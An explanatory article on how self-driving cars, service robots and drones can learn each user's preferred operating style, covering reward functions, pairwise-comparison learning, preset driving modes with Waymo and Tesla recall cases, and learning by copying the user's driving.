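# Learning each user's preferences for self-driving cars, service robots and drones

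## How a machine's operating style is specified

Self-driving cars, service robots and drones can often do the same task safely in several ways, and users differ in which they prefer. A machine's operating style is how it does such a task: how fast it goes, what gaps it leaves, how smoothly it moves and how close it comes to people. Engineers can program one style for everyone, or they can build the machine to adapt its style to each user from simple feedback, mainly answers to the question "which of these two did you prefer?"

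When a driverless taxi reaches the end of a slip road and a gap opens in the traffic, it can accelerate into the gap, which saves time but presses the passenger into the seat, or wait for a longer one, which is slower and gentler. If both are safe, the traffic code requires neither, and the better choice depends on the passenger. According to electrive's *El estilo de conducción de Waymo da un giro* (2025), a trade-press report, passengers and other road users had criticised the cars of the American robotaxi company Waymo for hesitating too long when merging. Passengers later noticed many of the cars driving far more assertively, and some compared them to an aggressive taxi driver. Waymo described the change as "confidently assertive", according to WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), a radio interview. The interview also mentions illegal U-turns,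 which are a matter of law rather than style. The rest of the disagreement is about taste, and Waymo settled it through its programming rather than rider by rider.

A delivery robot in the corridor of an apartment building has a similar choice to make when a resident walks towards it. It can carry on and swerve late, slow down, stop, or move aside well in advance. In *Look Further* (2026), Shiba, Obata and colleagues tested all four behaviours on 42 employees of their company, Woven by Toyota, who walked past the robot and rated each encounter. In a straight corridor, participants rated moving aside from eight metres away as the safest and smoothest. At a blind corner, no behaviour came out best, and many participants barely noticed a difference. Among those who did, some wanted a visible sign that the robot had detected them, while others preferred it to do nothing special. Similar choices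 arise for robots inside the home. The preferences in *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle household objects, include speeding up, slowing down, avoiding sudden acceleration and keeping away from the stove.

People can also prefer different flying styles in a drone. In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*, Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026) had three members of their laboratory tune the backflip of a small quadcopter, a drone with four rotors. All three started from the same settings, could change only two numbers (the timing of the climb and of the recovery), and compared flips over 15 trials each. One ended with a small flip, one with a round flip and one with a fast flip. All three final flips worked, but two or three trials per person ended in a crash, so some of the available settings were unsafe. Three colleagues are also far too few to show how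 much preferences differ among the public.

### States, actions and rewards

Engineers describe all of these cases in the same few terms. The state is the machine's situation at one moment. For a car, this includes its position, heading and speed, and the positions and speeds of the vehicles around it. An action is the command the machine carries out at that moment, such as an acceleration and a steering angle. A trajectory is a recorded or simulated sequence of states and actions. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated highway car whose controller issues a new command every quarter of a second, so a one-minute trajectory contains 240 actions. A policy is the rule or network that turns what the machine senses into its next action.

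Nobody can write down the right action for every state in advance. Engineers therefore usually specify what counts as good behaviour and leave a computer to find the actions. The specification is a reward function, a formula or network that gives each trajectory a score, with higher scores for better behaviour. A common form adds up a handful of features, which are measured qualities of the trajectory, each multiplied by a weight:

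R(trajectory) = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + … + wₙ × featureₙ

*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023) gives average speed and the smallest distance to another car as typical driving features. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) uses seven features: closeness to the centre of the lane, closeness to the edge of the road, alignment with the road, distance to other cars, speed, a preference for the right-hand lane and a penalty for reversing. More of a feature raises the score if its weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative, and the size of the weight sets how much the feature counts relative to the others.

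In this form, the features describe what happened on the road, and the weights describe how much the user cares about each feature. Two passengers can agree on how fast a merge was and how hard it pushed them but still want different driving, because they weigh speed and discomfort differently. Personalising the car then means finding the right small set of weights for each person.

A weighted sum also cannot express a preference for something that no feature measures, and it handles sharp limits badly. Mo and colleagues invented a passenger who was content until motion sickness reached 1 on a scale from 0 to 10 and miserable after that. For the version of this passenger most prone to sickness, driving with the learned weights kept sickness below 1 in three of four test drives, but it reached 1.079 in the fourth, which made the average result much worse. Some researchers replace the sum with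 a more flexible function, such as a neural network, which needs more feedback to train.

### From a reward to a policy

A reward function scores behaviour but does not produce any. There are two usual ways of getting from one to the other.

With planning, the computer works out the policy's choice when it needs to act. It predicts where various sequences of actions would lead, scores each predicted trajectory and starts on the best one. Mo and colleagues' controller plans ten seconds ahead, carries out only the first command, and then plans again from the new state. It minimises a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. New weights take effect at the next plan. For a simulated passenger who cared only about speed and was not very prone to sickness, the learning procedure put 0.865 of the weight on speed, and the car averaged 18.81 metres per second over four test drives. For one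 who also disliked acceleration and nausea, it put 0.135 on speed and 0.806 on motion sickness, and the average fell to 17.16 metres per second. Both passengers were formulas, so the result shows that the weights change how the car drives but cannot show that people would be happier in it.

Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error, usually in a simulator. The policy acts, the reward function scores the outcome, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that it chooses high-scoring actions more often. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal for a drone as the largest expected sum of rewards over a trajectory, with each later reward multiplied by a further discount factor between 0 and 1. Training happens before deployment, and the trained policy can then react very quickly. The drawback for personal style is that new reward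 weights normally require more training, unless the policy takes the weights as an input.

### The learning loop

A passenger knows that a merge felt rough but cannot say that discomfort should have a weight of −0.2. In *Active preference-based learning of reward functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues point out that people struggle to rate a behaviour numerically, and also to demonstrate an aggressive driving manoeuvre or the motion of a robot arm with many joints. However, people can usually say which of two behaviours they liked better.

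Learning from such answers runs in a loop. The machine shows the user a query, which is a pair of behaviours that often start from the same situation. The user picks one, and the software records the choice as a comparison. The software then updates the reward function to better fit all the comparisons so far, generally by raising the score of what the user chose relative to what the user rejected. Next it improves the policy against the updated reward, by planning or by reinforcement learning. It draws a new query from the improved policy's behaviour, and the loop repeats. When the policy comes from reinforcement learning, the whole procedure is called preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL). According to *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), the defining feature of PbRL is that nobody supplies the reward function in advance.

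Repeating the cycle of comparisons and training matters because early queries show only the machine's early, unskilled behaviour. A user who has seen only two clumsy merges can say which is less bad, but not how a good one should feel. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) repeats the cycle for this reason in simulated jet flying, with each better pilot program generating better trajectories for the next batch of comparisons.

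Systems carry out these steps differently. Menn and colleagues compare each new backflip with the best one so far, so every query after the first requires only one flight. Mo and colleagues update after every eight drives, without asking the passenger anything. They assume that sensors can read the passenger's emotions and that the passenger prefers whichever drive had the higher average score.

### Two riders at one merge

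The earlier example of the robotaxi on a slip road can be reduced to two features, speed and discomfort. Merging now scores 1.0 on speed and 0.8 on discomfort, while waiting scores 0.3 and 0.1. Rider 1 is in a hurry and minds discomfort only slightly, with a weight of 0.8 on speed and −0.2 on discomfort. Rider 2 has weights of 0.3 and −0.7.

| | Speed | Discomfort | Reward for rider 1 | Reward for rider 2 |
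|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge now | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 × 1.0 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.3 × 1.0 − 0.7 × 0.8 = −0.26 |
| Wait | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.22 | 0.3 × 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.02 |

Given the same road, traffic and choice of two manoeuvres, a car merges if it maximises rider 1's reward and waits if it maximises rider 2's.

The car does not know these weights, however, and has to infer them from answers. People's answers are not perfectly reliable, least of all when two options are close. The usual way to allow for this is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes as the prevalent approach to learning from pairwise comparisons. It turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

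P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

If A and B have equal rewards, the probability is one half. It rises to about 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and to about 95% if it is higher by 3. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it.

For rider 1, merging has an advantage of 0.64 − 0.22 = 0.42, and the formula gives a 60% chance that this rider will say they prefer to merge. For rider 2, waiting has an advantage of 0.02 − (−0.26) = 0.28, which gives a 57% chance that this rider will say they prefer to wait. Both riders would therefore often give the answer that does not fit their own weights.

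A single answer is therefore weak evidence. Suppose a new passenger is equally likely to be rider 1 or rider 2, and says "merge". Rider 1 gives that answer 60% of the time and rider 2 gives it 43% of the time, so the probability that the passenger is rider 1 rises from 50% to only 58%. Bıyık and colleagues note that one comparison can provide at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. This answer provides only about a fiftieth of a bit, because the riders' answers are so noisy and the options are so close.

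The noise in real people's answers has to be measured. Basu and colleagues multiply the difference in reward by a "rationality coefficient", which is higher for people who make fewer mistakes, and in a small pilot they estimated it at 1.6 for plain comparisons. In the merging example, that would raise rider 1's 60% to 66%. The coefficient depends on the units of the features and weights, so a value from one study does not carry over to a car with different features. The same person also answers more consistently when the two trajectories differ more in reward.

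### Where the style should come from

Researchers and manufacturers disagree about who or what should supply the weights or other settings that determine a machine's style. The fixed-rules view is that engineers should choose the style for everybody, perhaps offering a few preset modes such as "comfort" and "sport". The copying view is that the machine should observe how the user does the task and do it the same way. The comparisons view is that the machine should learn a reward function from the user's choices between pairs of behaviours, whether or not the user could perform either of them. The direct-setting view is that users should state the trade-off themselves. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) takes this approach, and its robot kept furthest from people in an office, a home kitchen and a supermarket when its setting for distance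 to people was switched on. These positions can be combined. *STAGE* (2026), for example, learns a continuous value for driving style from comparisons, then feeds that value to the driving policy as an input.

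## Fixed rules and preset modes, and where they fail across users

The main argument for giving every machine the same operating style is safety. Engineers can inspect one style and test it thoroughly before release, and other road users can learn what to expect from it. If the style has a fault, the company can fix every machine with one software update.

### One style across a whole fleet

A single policy is easier to test because engineers can run it through thousands of traffic situations and study the failures. If every passenger had personal weights, engineers would have to show that the car stays safe under any weights a passenger might end up with. Uniformity also helps people outside the car. A cyclist who has watched one robotaxi give way at a junction has some reason to expect the same from the next one, at least until the company changes the driving style, as Waymo did in 2025.

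Waymo's two recalls of November 2026 are an example of correction across a fleet. The company filed both on 19 November with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned junctions where a police officer directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had been obeying an officer's signals until something briefly blocked the officer from view (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*). Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

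The other recall concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo is still working on a remedy. Rivers counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide, which is also a fleet-wide correction, although a crude one.

Waymo had tried to fix a similar fault earlier in the year. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 Waymo vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones at speed. On 18 May, seven of them drove between cones into lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June, and every driverless car had the new version by 29 June. The autumn incidents therefore happened in cars that already had the fix. The May incidents also show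 a drawback of uniformity, since a fault in shared software is present in every car at once.

Waymo had similar trouble with school buses. Some cars that had stopped for a bus started moving again while its red lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). All the affected cars had new software by the time Waymo filed that recall in December 2025. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

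A company can thus change thousands of cars within two weeks, but a fast update may not work. The faults in these recalls also involved law and safety, where cars need to behave the same way for every passenger. For example, nobody should have a personal setting for how the car responds to school buses. The recalls are good evidence for shared rules of that kind, but they provide little evidence about whether all passengers should get the same gap to the car ahead.

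### How engineers write the rules

One way to fix a style is to write the reward function by hand, choosing both the features and the weights. Katz, Maleki and colleagues, in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, start from four hand-written features for a simulated car on a road with one other car: staying in lane, keeping up speed, pointing along the road and avoiding a collision. The speed feature is −(v − 1)², where v is the speed as a fraction of the maximum. Driving at 80% of the maximum costs 0.04, and driving at 50% costs 0.25. The collision feature is

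−exp(−(7 × Δx² + 3 × Δy²))

where Δx is the sideways distance between the two cars and Δy is the distance along the road. It equals −1 when the cars are in the same place and rises towards 0 as they separate. Katz and colleagues chose the 7 and the 3 to suit the proportions of a car.

The lanes in this simulation are 0.17 units apart, so a car driving exactly alongside another in the next lane scores −0.82, which is nearly as bad as a crash. The formula therefore determines much of how driving side by side is scored before anyone has chosen a weight. Some passengers would barely notice a lorry alongside them and others would hate it, but the feature has the same value for both. A hand-written reward can also be a poor guide to what people like. In Merk and colleagues' work on acrobatic drones, one such reward agreed with a human judge on only 60.7% of comparisons.

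Engineers can also restrict actions directly by capping acceleration, setting a minimum gap, or listing the conditions under which the machine may do something. Tesla's "rolling stop" function used such a list to decide when a car could pass through an all-way stop, a junction where every driver must stop, at up to 5.6 miles per hour without stopping. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the driver had to have enabled the function in the profile settings, and the car had to be approaching the all-way stop below that speed. No relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists could be nearby, visibility had to be sufficient, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

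Anyone can read a rule like that and judge it without waiting for a crash. Tesla discussed it with NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022, and on 20 January decided to disable it in all 53,822 affected cars. The company knew of no collisions caused by it. The function had been on the road since October 2020, so it went uncorrected for more than a year even though it was easy to inspect.

Another problem with weighted sums is that a large enough gain on one feature can make up for a loss on any other. With badly chosen weights, enough extra speed will outweigh an added risk of collision. Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed "rulebooks" as an alternative. Each rule measures how badly a trajectory violates it, and engineers rank the rules by priority. In the simplest version, the computer compares two trajectories on the highest-ranked rule and turns to the next rule only if they tie. If "avoid collisions"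 ranks above "make progress", no amount of progress can make up for a worse collision score.

The order of the rules then matters a great deal. In its filing on the spring construction-zone incidents, Waymo said its software had failed to recognise the zones, wrongly given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. However the software represents those priorities, the June remedy included giving construction zones more priority.

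A strict ranking suits law and safety better than it suits taste. In the robotaxi example, merging now is faster and waiting is more comfortable. If comfort ranks above speed, the car waits even when merging would be only slightly less comfortable, and if speed ranks first, it merges however rough the manoeuvre is. Most passengers would accept a little discomfort to save a lot of time, but a strict ranking cannot express that trade-off unless engineers add thresholds. Helou and colleagues, in *The Reasonable Crowd*, compared a hand-written rulebook with people's choices between different ways through the same traffic scene. Such a comparison can help engineers find a ranking that fits most people, but no single ranking can fit people whose preferences conflict.

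Written rules also don't cover every situation. On one freeway, a Waymo car met a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave slowly across the lanes to hold traffic back. The car tried to overtake and drove briefly onto the shoulder. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes meeting such a roadblock for the first time and slowing down without knowing any rule about it. Hogan argues that driving is partly social behaviour and that companies will have to deal with the cases rules don't cover as they come up. That is a fair criticism of written rules, but learning a passenger's merging preferences would not have prepared the car any better for the roadblock.

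### Preset modes and the regulators' response

Carmakers can keep most of the advantages of engineered rules and still offer some choice by building several styles instead of one. Tesla does this in its supervised driving system, in which the car steers, brakes and changes lanes but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the owner's manual, lists five speed profiles:

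| Profile | How the car drives |
|---|---|
| Sloth (the default) | Below the speed limit |
| Chill | In slower lanes, with very few lane changes |
| Standard | At normal speed, matching the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Faster, with more lane changes |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry, with more lane changes still |

The driver picks a profile on the touchscreen or with a scroll wheel, and the car keeps that choice for the next trip. The available profiles vary by market. The June 2026 Australian version offered the first four profiles but not Mad Max, according to The Driven, a news site about electric cars.

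These profiles replaced a more precise control. Drivers used to set a maximum speed, but the scroll wheel now changes the profile instead, according to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.4.5*. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, has called the old speed setting an "anti pattern", meaning a bad design habit, and Tesla does not plan to bring it back. IT之家's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, adds that the company instead wants to train the system to fit each driver's preferences.

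Many owners were unhappy with this. Some found Standard too fast, while others found that even Mad Max sometimes drove below the limit. The profiles also changed between software updates, occasionally by a lot. Some owners said they often had to take over because the car was going at the wrong speed. People who complain online are not a representative sample, so these complaints don't show how many drivers the profiles suit. But many owners wanted to control the speed themselves and have the profile control only the driving style. Each profile sets both, so none suits someone who likes to drive fast and stay in one lane.

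American regulators have mostly put the responsibility on the driver. In October 2025, after some drivers reported that Mad Max could exceed posted speed limits, NHTSA asked Tesla for information. "The human behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving the vehicle," it said, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). Earlier that month the agency had opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas, citing 58 reports of traffic violations that included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. The investigation covers the whole driving system, so these figures don't show whether Mad Max is more dangerous than Chill. NHTSA had been stricter about another preset behavior, the rolling stop, which The Drive's *Tesla recalls 54000 cars with FSD Beta for rolling through stop signs* ties to the "Average" and "Assertive" profiles of the time.

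A robotaxi has no driver to hold responsible, so an operator that let passengers choose an assertive driving profile would presumably be responsible for the result. This gives operators a reason to limit the choice.

European authorities have restricted the settings drivers can choose. Tesla's European software let drivers set a margin of up to 50% above the speed limit. On 3 November 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's request to reduce this to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). On a road with a limit of 100 kilometres per hour, the highest speed a driver can allow falls from 150 to 110. IT之家's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026) reports that the margin also resets to zero every time the car starts and that other speed-related functions are off by default. The car therefore no longer saves the driver's chosen margin between trips.

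Authorities and campaigners disagree about whether even 10% is acceptable. Germany's transport ministry agreed to it because slightly exceeding the limit can sometimes help traffic flow, according to Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, had asked EU member states to reject two of Tesla's speed functions. Its statement on one of them is titled *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026). Ten member states had accepted the system by early November, and approval across the EU needs at least fifteen. A vote could come on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). The dispute is over whether a speed setting is a matter of driving style or of law, because a speed that one driver prefers can be a speeding offence.

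### One reward for two riders

The two riders at the merge show how a single style can fail some users even when it is perfectly legal and safe. An engineer who wants one reward for both might average their weights. For speed, the average of 0.8 and 0.3 is 0.55, and for discomfort, the average of −0.2 and −0.7 is −0.45. With the same speed and discomfort scores as before, the two manoeuvres come out as follows:

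Merge now: 0.55 × 1.0 − 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.19

Wait: 0.55 × 0.3 − 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.12

With the average weights, which match neither rider's own, the car merges for both. Rider 1 prefers this manoeuvre, but rider 2 gets a reward of −0.26, when waiting would have given them 0.02.

Choosing the action with the highest average reward can also go against the majority. Merging is better than waiting by 0.42 for rider 1 and worse by 0.28 for rider 2. In a larger fleet where every passenger is like one of these two riders, merging has the higher average reward whenever more than 40% are like rider 1, because 0.28 / (0.42 + 0.28) = 0.4. With 45 passengers like rider 1 and 55 like rider 2, the car merges although most passengers would rather wait.

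The averaged rule gives the largest total reward across all passengers, but this justifies it only if a unit of reward means the same thing for everyone. Rewards learned from comparisons don't guarantee that. In the Bradley-Terry model, a person who answers more consistently gets larger weights. Suppose both riders keep the same tastes, but rider 2 answers so consistently that the software doubles their weights, to 0.6 and −1.4. The average becomes 0.7 and −0.8, merging scores 0.06, waiting scores 0.13, and the car now waits for everybody.

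Pooling many people's comparisons to learn one reward can go wrong in a similar way. Rider 1 says "merge" 60% of the time and rider 2 says it 43% of the time, so if both give the same number of answers, about 52% of the pooled answers favour merging. The Bradley-Terry reward that best fits this figure gives merging an advantage of about 0.07, the same as averaging the weights did. With only one reward function, the riders' disagreement is treated as noise, and the result describes one person who hardly cares which manoeuvre the car chooses instead of two people who lean in opposite directions. A million more answers would make the 52% more exact but would not reveal the two types unless the software recorded who gave each answer. Anyone who answered more often would also have more influence over the shared style.

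The damage is smaller when a compromise is available. Suppose the car could also merge gently, scoring 0.7 on speed and 0.4 on discomfort. The averaged reward would be 0.205, slightly higher than for either of the other manoeuvres, so the car would choose the gentle merge. Rider 1 would get 0.48 instead of their best score of 0.64, and rider 2 would get −0.07 instead of 0.02. Both lose a little, but rider 2 loses much less than in the abrupt merge. A single style is therefore easier to defend for qualities that can vary smoothly, such as cruising speed, than for choices between going and waiting.

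### When a few presets are enough

If every passenger resembled one of the two riders, the car could solve the merging problem by letting each passenger choose between a brisk preset and a gentle one. How well presets work for real users depends on how their preferences are distributed.

Suppose users differ only in how briskly they want a vehicle or robot to move, and their preferences are spread evenly on a scale from 0 (very gentle) to 1 (very brisk). If there are five presets, at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, every user is within 0.1 of a preset. That may well be close enough, even though these users form no clusters.

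Now suppose that people also differ in how large a gap they like, independently of how briskly they want to drive. Matching everyone equally closely on both qualities takes 5 × 5 = 25 presets, and a third independent quality raises the number to 125, which is more than most drivers would want to scroll through. A handful of presets works when users fall into a few groups, or when their preferences on different qualities go together. Tesla's profiles depend on the second condition. Speed and lane changes increase together from Sloth to Mad Max, so the profiles poorly serve drivers who want one without the other.

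### How far people differ

How well fixed styles work therefore depends on how much users disagree and on how many things. In some situations they seem to disagree little. For example, a fixed rule of moving aside early would probably work well for Shiba and colleagues' delivery robot in a straight corridor.

A 2026 study by Hertel, Nguyen and Cabrera found more variation in household tasks. Twenty participants first showed a robot arm how to do a task, such as putting dishes into a dishwasher. The robot then adapted how it did the task to each participant over a series of interactions. The researchers tested whether the robot could reuse the learned preference in a new task, such as closing the dishwasher, which would save the user from teaching it again.

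Users' preferences mostly did not carry over from one task to another, especially in how smooth the motion should be, and they also differed between users, according to *Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for learning from demonstration*, a press release from the study's publisher, ELSP. This is a problem both for a single fixed style and for presets that a user picks once. A "gentle" setting that suits someone when the robot is handling plates may annoy the same person when it is shutting a door. A manufacturer could offer presets for each task, but the user would then have to choose one for every job in the house.

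The study also provides some evidence for shared rules. Participants generally wanted the robot to move much more smoothly than they had in their own demonstrations. An engineer could make smooth motion the default for everyone and let users adjust it by task. The experiment covered only short tasks and one robot arm. Its twenty participants were enough to find differences between users, but too few to establish whether users fall into groups that a few presets could serve.

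The evidence from driving is harder to interpret. Sadigh and colleagues learned driving rewards from comparisons and found that the rewards were similar across participants. This could mean that one average style would suit everyone, but Katz and colleagues suspected that the similarity came from the choice of features. If a reward can only describe lane-keeping, speed, heading and collisions, it will be similar for nearly everyone, because nearly everyone wants to stay in lane, keep moving, face forwards and not crash.

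Katz and colleagues tested this with 15 licensed drivers. Each driver answered 100 queries that the software chose based on their earlier answers, then 75 more that were the same for everyone. With only the four hand-written features, the best trajectory was almost identical for every participant except user 13. This user had often chosen trajectories with reversing, and their car began by moving backwards. The researchers then added a fifth feature for each participant, a small neural network trained on that person's answers. The network received the car's position across the road, its heading, its speed and its distance from the other car.

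With the extra feature, the reward predicted answers to the 75 common queries better for 14 of the 15 participants, by 2% to 21%. The best trajectories also became visibly different from one another. For user 1, the learned feature was highest just to the left of the other car. The network received only the distance between the cars, so it could not distinguish whether the other car was in front or behind. When Katz and colleagues added an input that showed whether the gap along the road was growing or shrinking, the network also learned that user 1 preferred to be ahead of the other car, which none of the hand-written features could have expressed.

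This makes the earlier agreement between drivers a much weaker argument for one style, but it does not prove that drivers differ widely. The better predictions show that the four features left something out, which could be largely the same for everyone. A single extra feature learned from all 15 people's answers might have predicted nearly as well, and Katz and colleagues planned to try such a universal feature in later work. Some of the variety in the trajectories may also be accidental, since each network started from random values and learned from only 70 answers. A more direct test would use one participant's reward to predict another's answers and measure how much accuracy falls.

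In the same experiment, the learned feature added risk and no benefit for one user, which is a reason not to replace fixed features entirely. It improved predictions of every participant's answers except user 3's, and user 3 was also the only one whose best trajectory with the learned feature was not safe. The hand-written features had already predicted user 3's answers better than anyone else's.

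### What remains of the case for one style

The ability to correct a whole fleet is the practical advantage of a single style that survives personalisation best. It depends on shared software, which cars with different styles can still have. Tesla removed the rolling stop from every affected car with one update, whichever profile its driver had chosen. A company could likewise correct how its cars recognise construction zones, even if every passenger had different weights for speed and comfort.

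Testing gets harder only gradually as the number of styles grows. Five profiles need five sets of tests, which a large carmaker can afford. Weights that can take any value are harder to test, because engineers have to cover the extremes and the combinations as well as the typical settings, unless fixed rules limit what the car can do, whatever the weights.

Predictability for other road users is the advantage of fixed rules with the least evidence. People on the road already deal with human drivers who vary widely, and cautious and brisk cars can both be predictable if they signal clearly and obey the law. However, pedestrians cannot see which driving profile a passenger has chosen, and they never agreed to it.

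Fixed rules are easiest to defend where the law already decides the matter, where nearly all users want the same thing, and for new users who have not yet given any feedback. When it comes to the size of a gap or how briskly to make a legal merge, a company that uses one style for everybody gives some passengers a ride that suits them less well. Whether personalisation is worthwhile depends on how much better it would suit those passengers and how much feedback it would need.

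## Copying how the user drives

A car that copies its owner's driving can adapt without asking the owner any questions. The owner drives as usual, and on every trip the car records the surrounding traffic and how the owner steers, accelerates and brakes. Software then fits a policy or a reward function to the recordings. The copied style is also familiar, so the owner can expect the car to brake where they would and will notice more easily if it doesn't.

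Many engineers assume that people want an automated car to drive much as they do, and *STAGE* starts from the premise that users expect this. *Should my automated car drive as I do?* reports that studies consistently find that mimicking the user improves comfort and other parts of the experience, but several experiments contradict this. The paper also notes that few studies have examined whether the benefit depends on trust or the weather.

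### From recordings to a policy

Imitation learning trains a policy to do what a person did. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, every recorded moment is an example that pairs a state with the person's action. Training adjusts the policy to make this sum as small as possible:

Σ (policy's action in state t − person's action in state t)²

If the owner braked at 2 metres per second squared and the policy proposes 1.5, that moment adds 0.25 to the sum of squared errors. Nobody has to write a reward function, but a small steering error can take the car somewhere the owner never went, where the recording has no example to follow, and the errors can then grow. Pooling several people's recordings leaves the policy with contradictory examples because drivers act differently in the same scene, as Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous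 Driving*.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from the recording by searching for weights that score the person's driving above the alternatives they passed up. A common version assumes that the probability that a person chooses a trajectory rises exponentially with its reward. With only two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again, applied to what someone did instead of what they said they preferred.

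Suppose a driver merges at once in 8 out of 10 gaps like the one in the robotaxi example. The odds are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so merging must have an advantage of 1.39 in this driver's reward. Merging adds 0.7 to speed and 0.7 to discomfort, which gives

0.7 × w(speed) + 0.7 × w(discomfort) = 1.39

Weights of about 2.0 and 0 fit this equation, and so do 3.6 and −1.6. The first pair describes someone who doesn't mind discomfort at all, and the other describes someone who minds it a good deal. Another kind of gap can separate them. If merging there adds 0.7 to speed but only 0.2 to discomfort, and the driver takes 9 gaps out of 10, then

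0.7 × w(speed) + 0.2 × w(discomfort) = 2.20

Only 3.6 and −1.6 fit both equations. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore needs recordings from varied situations, but the reward it learns can also score manoeuvres on roads the owner has never driven.

However, these weights describe the person's preferences when driving. If the same person minds discomfort two and a half times as much as a passenger, the weight on discomfort becomes −4.0, and waiting becomes preferable to merging in the first kind of gap. More recordings of the person driving would not reveal this difference.

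### Whether people want a copy of themselves

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested the premise on 15 students. The students first drove a 9.6-mile simulated route with 14 tasks, such as changing lanes behind a slowing car or turning at traffic lights. At a later session they rode as passengers through six of these tasks, combined into four, each driven in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own.

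The passengers did not know that one of the four driving styles was their own. In a pilot, some people had recognised their own driving from quirks of the simulator, such as an overly stiff brake. The researchers therefore adjusted the controls, changed the scenery and the other cars, shuffled the tasks and smoothed out sideways wobble on the expressway. They scored each drive's defensiveness using features such as the gap to the car ahead, the braking distance and the speed in turns. The passengers rated each style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

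Nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own on at least one task, and the preferred styles were on average significantly more defensive than the participants' own. The difference was significant when a slow car forced a lane change in front of fast traffic and at a left turn after a red light. In a simpler lane change, the average choice was slightly more aggressive than the participants' own driving, because several had left more room than even the defensive car did. One complained about a replay of their own driving: "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

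Many other participants also misjudged their own style. Depending on the task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which style that was. The defensiveness of the style people preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with that of the style they believed was theirs, but the correlation between believed and actual style was only 0.40. A user who asks for a car that "drives like me" may therefore be disappointed by an accurate copy. Participants may also have decided that a ride resembled their own driving because they enjoyed it.

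Only 15 people took part, 12 of them aged 18 to 24, and the simulator did not move, so they could not feel the braking or the turns. They could choose among only four styles, which may not have included the one they wanted. The statistical tests also treated each person's answers on the four tasks as separate observations, which makes the results look more certain than a sample of 15 justifies. Six participants never preferred another style to their own, so copying their driving might have suited them.

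Later experiments added motion. Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, put participants in a car cabin on a moving platform and secretly recorded how they steered along a winding rural road while the car controlled its own speed. Ten of the 42 participants dropped out with motion sickness. The other 32 then rode along the same road in four styles and rated each for comfort out of ten:

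| Steering style | Average comfort |
|---|---|
| Passive | 8.40 |
| Centre of the lane | 7.92 |
| Replay of the participant's own steering | 7.06 |
| Sporty | 5.80 |

Ratings of the replay varied much more than ratings of the passive style, so some people evidently liked a replay of their own driving. A replay also repeats a person's mistakes, so some of the difference in ratings may come from clumsy steering rather than style.

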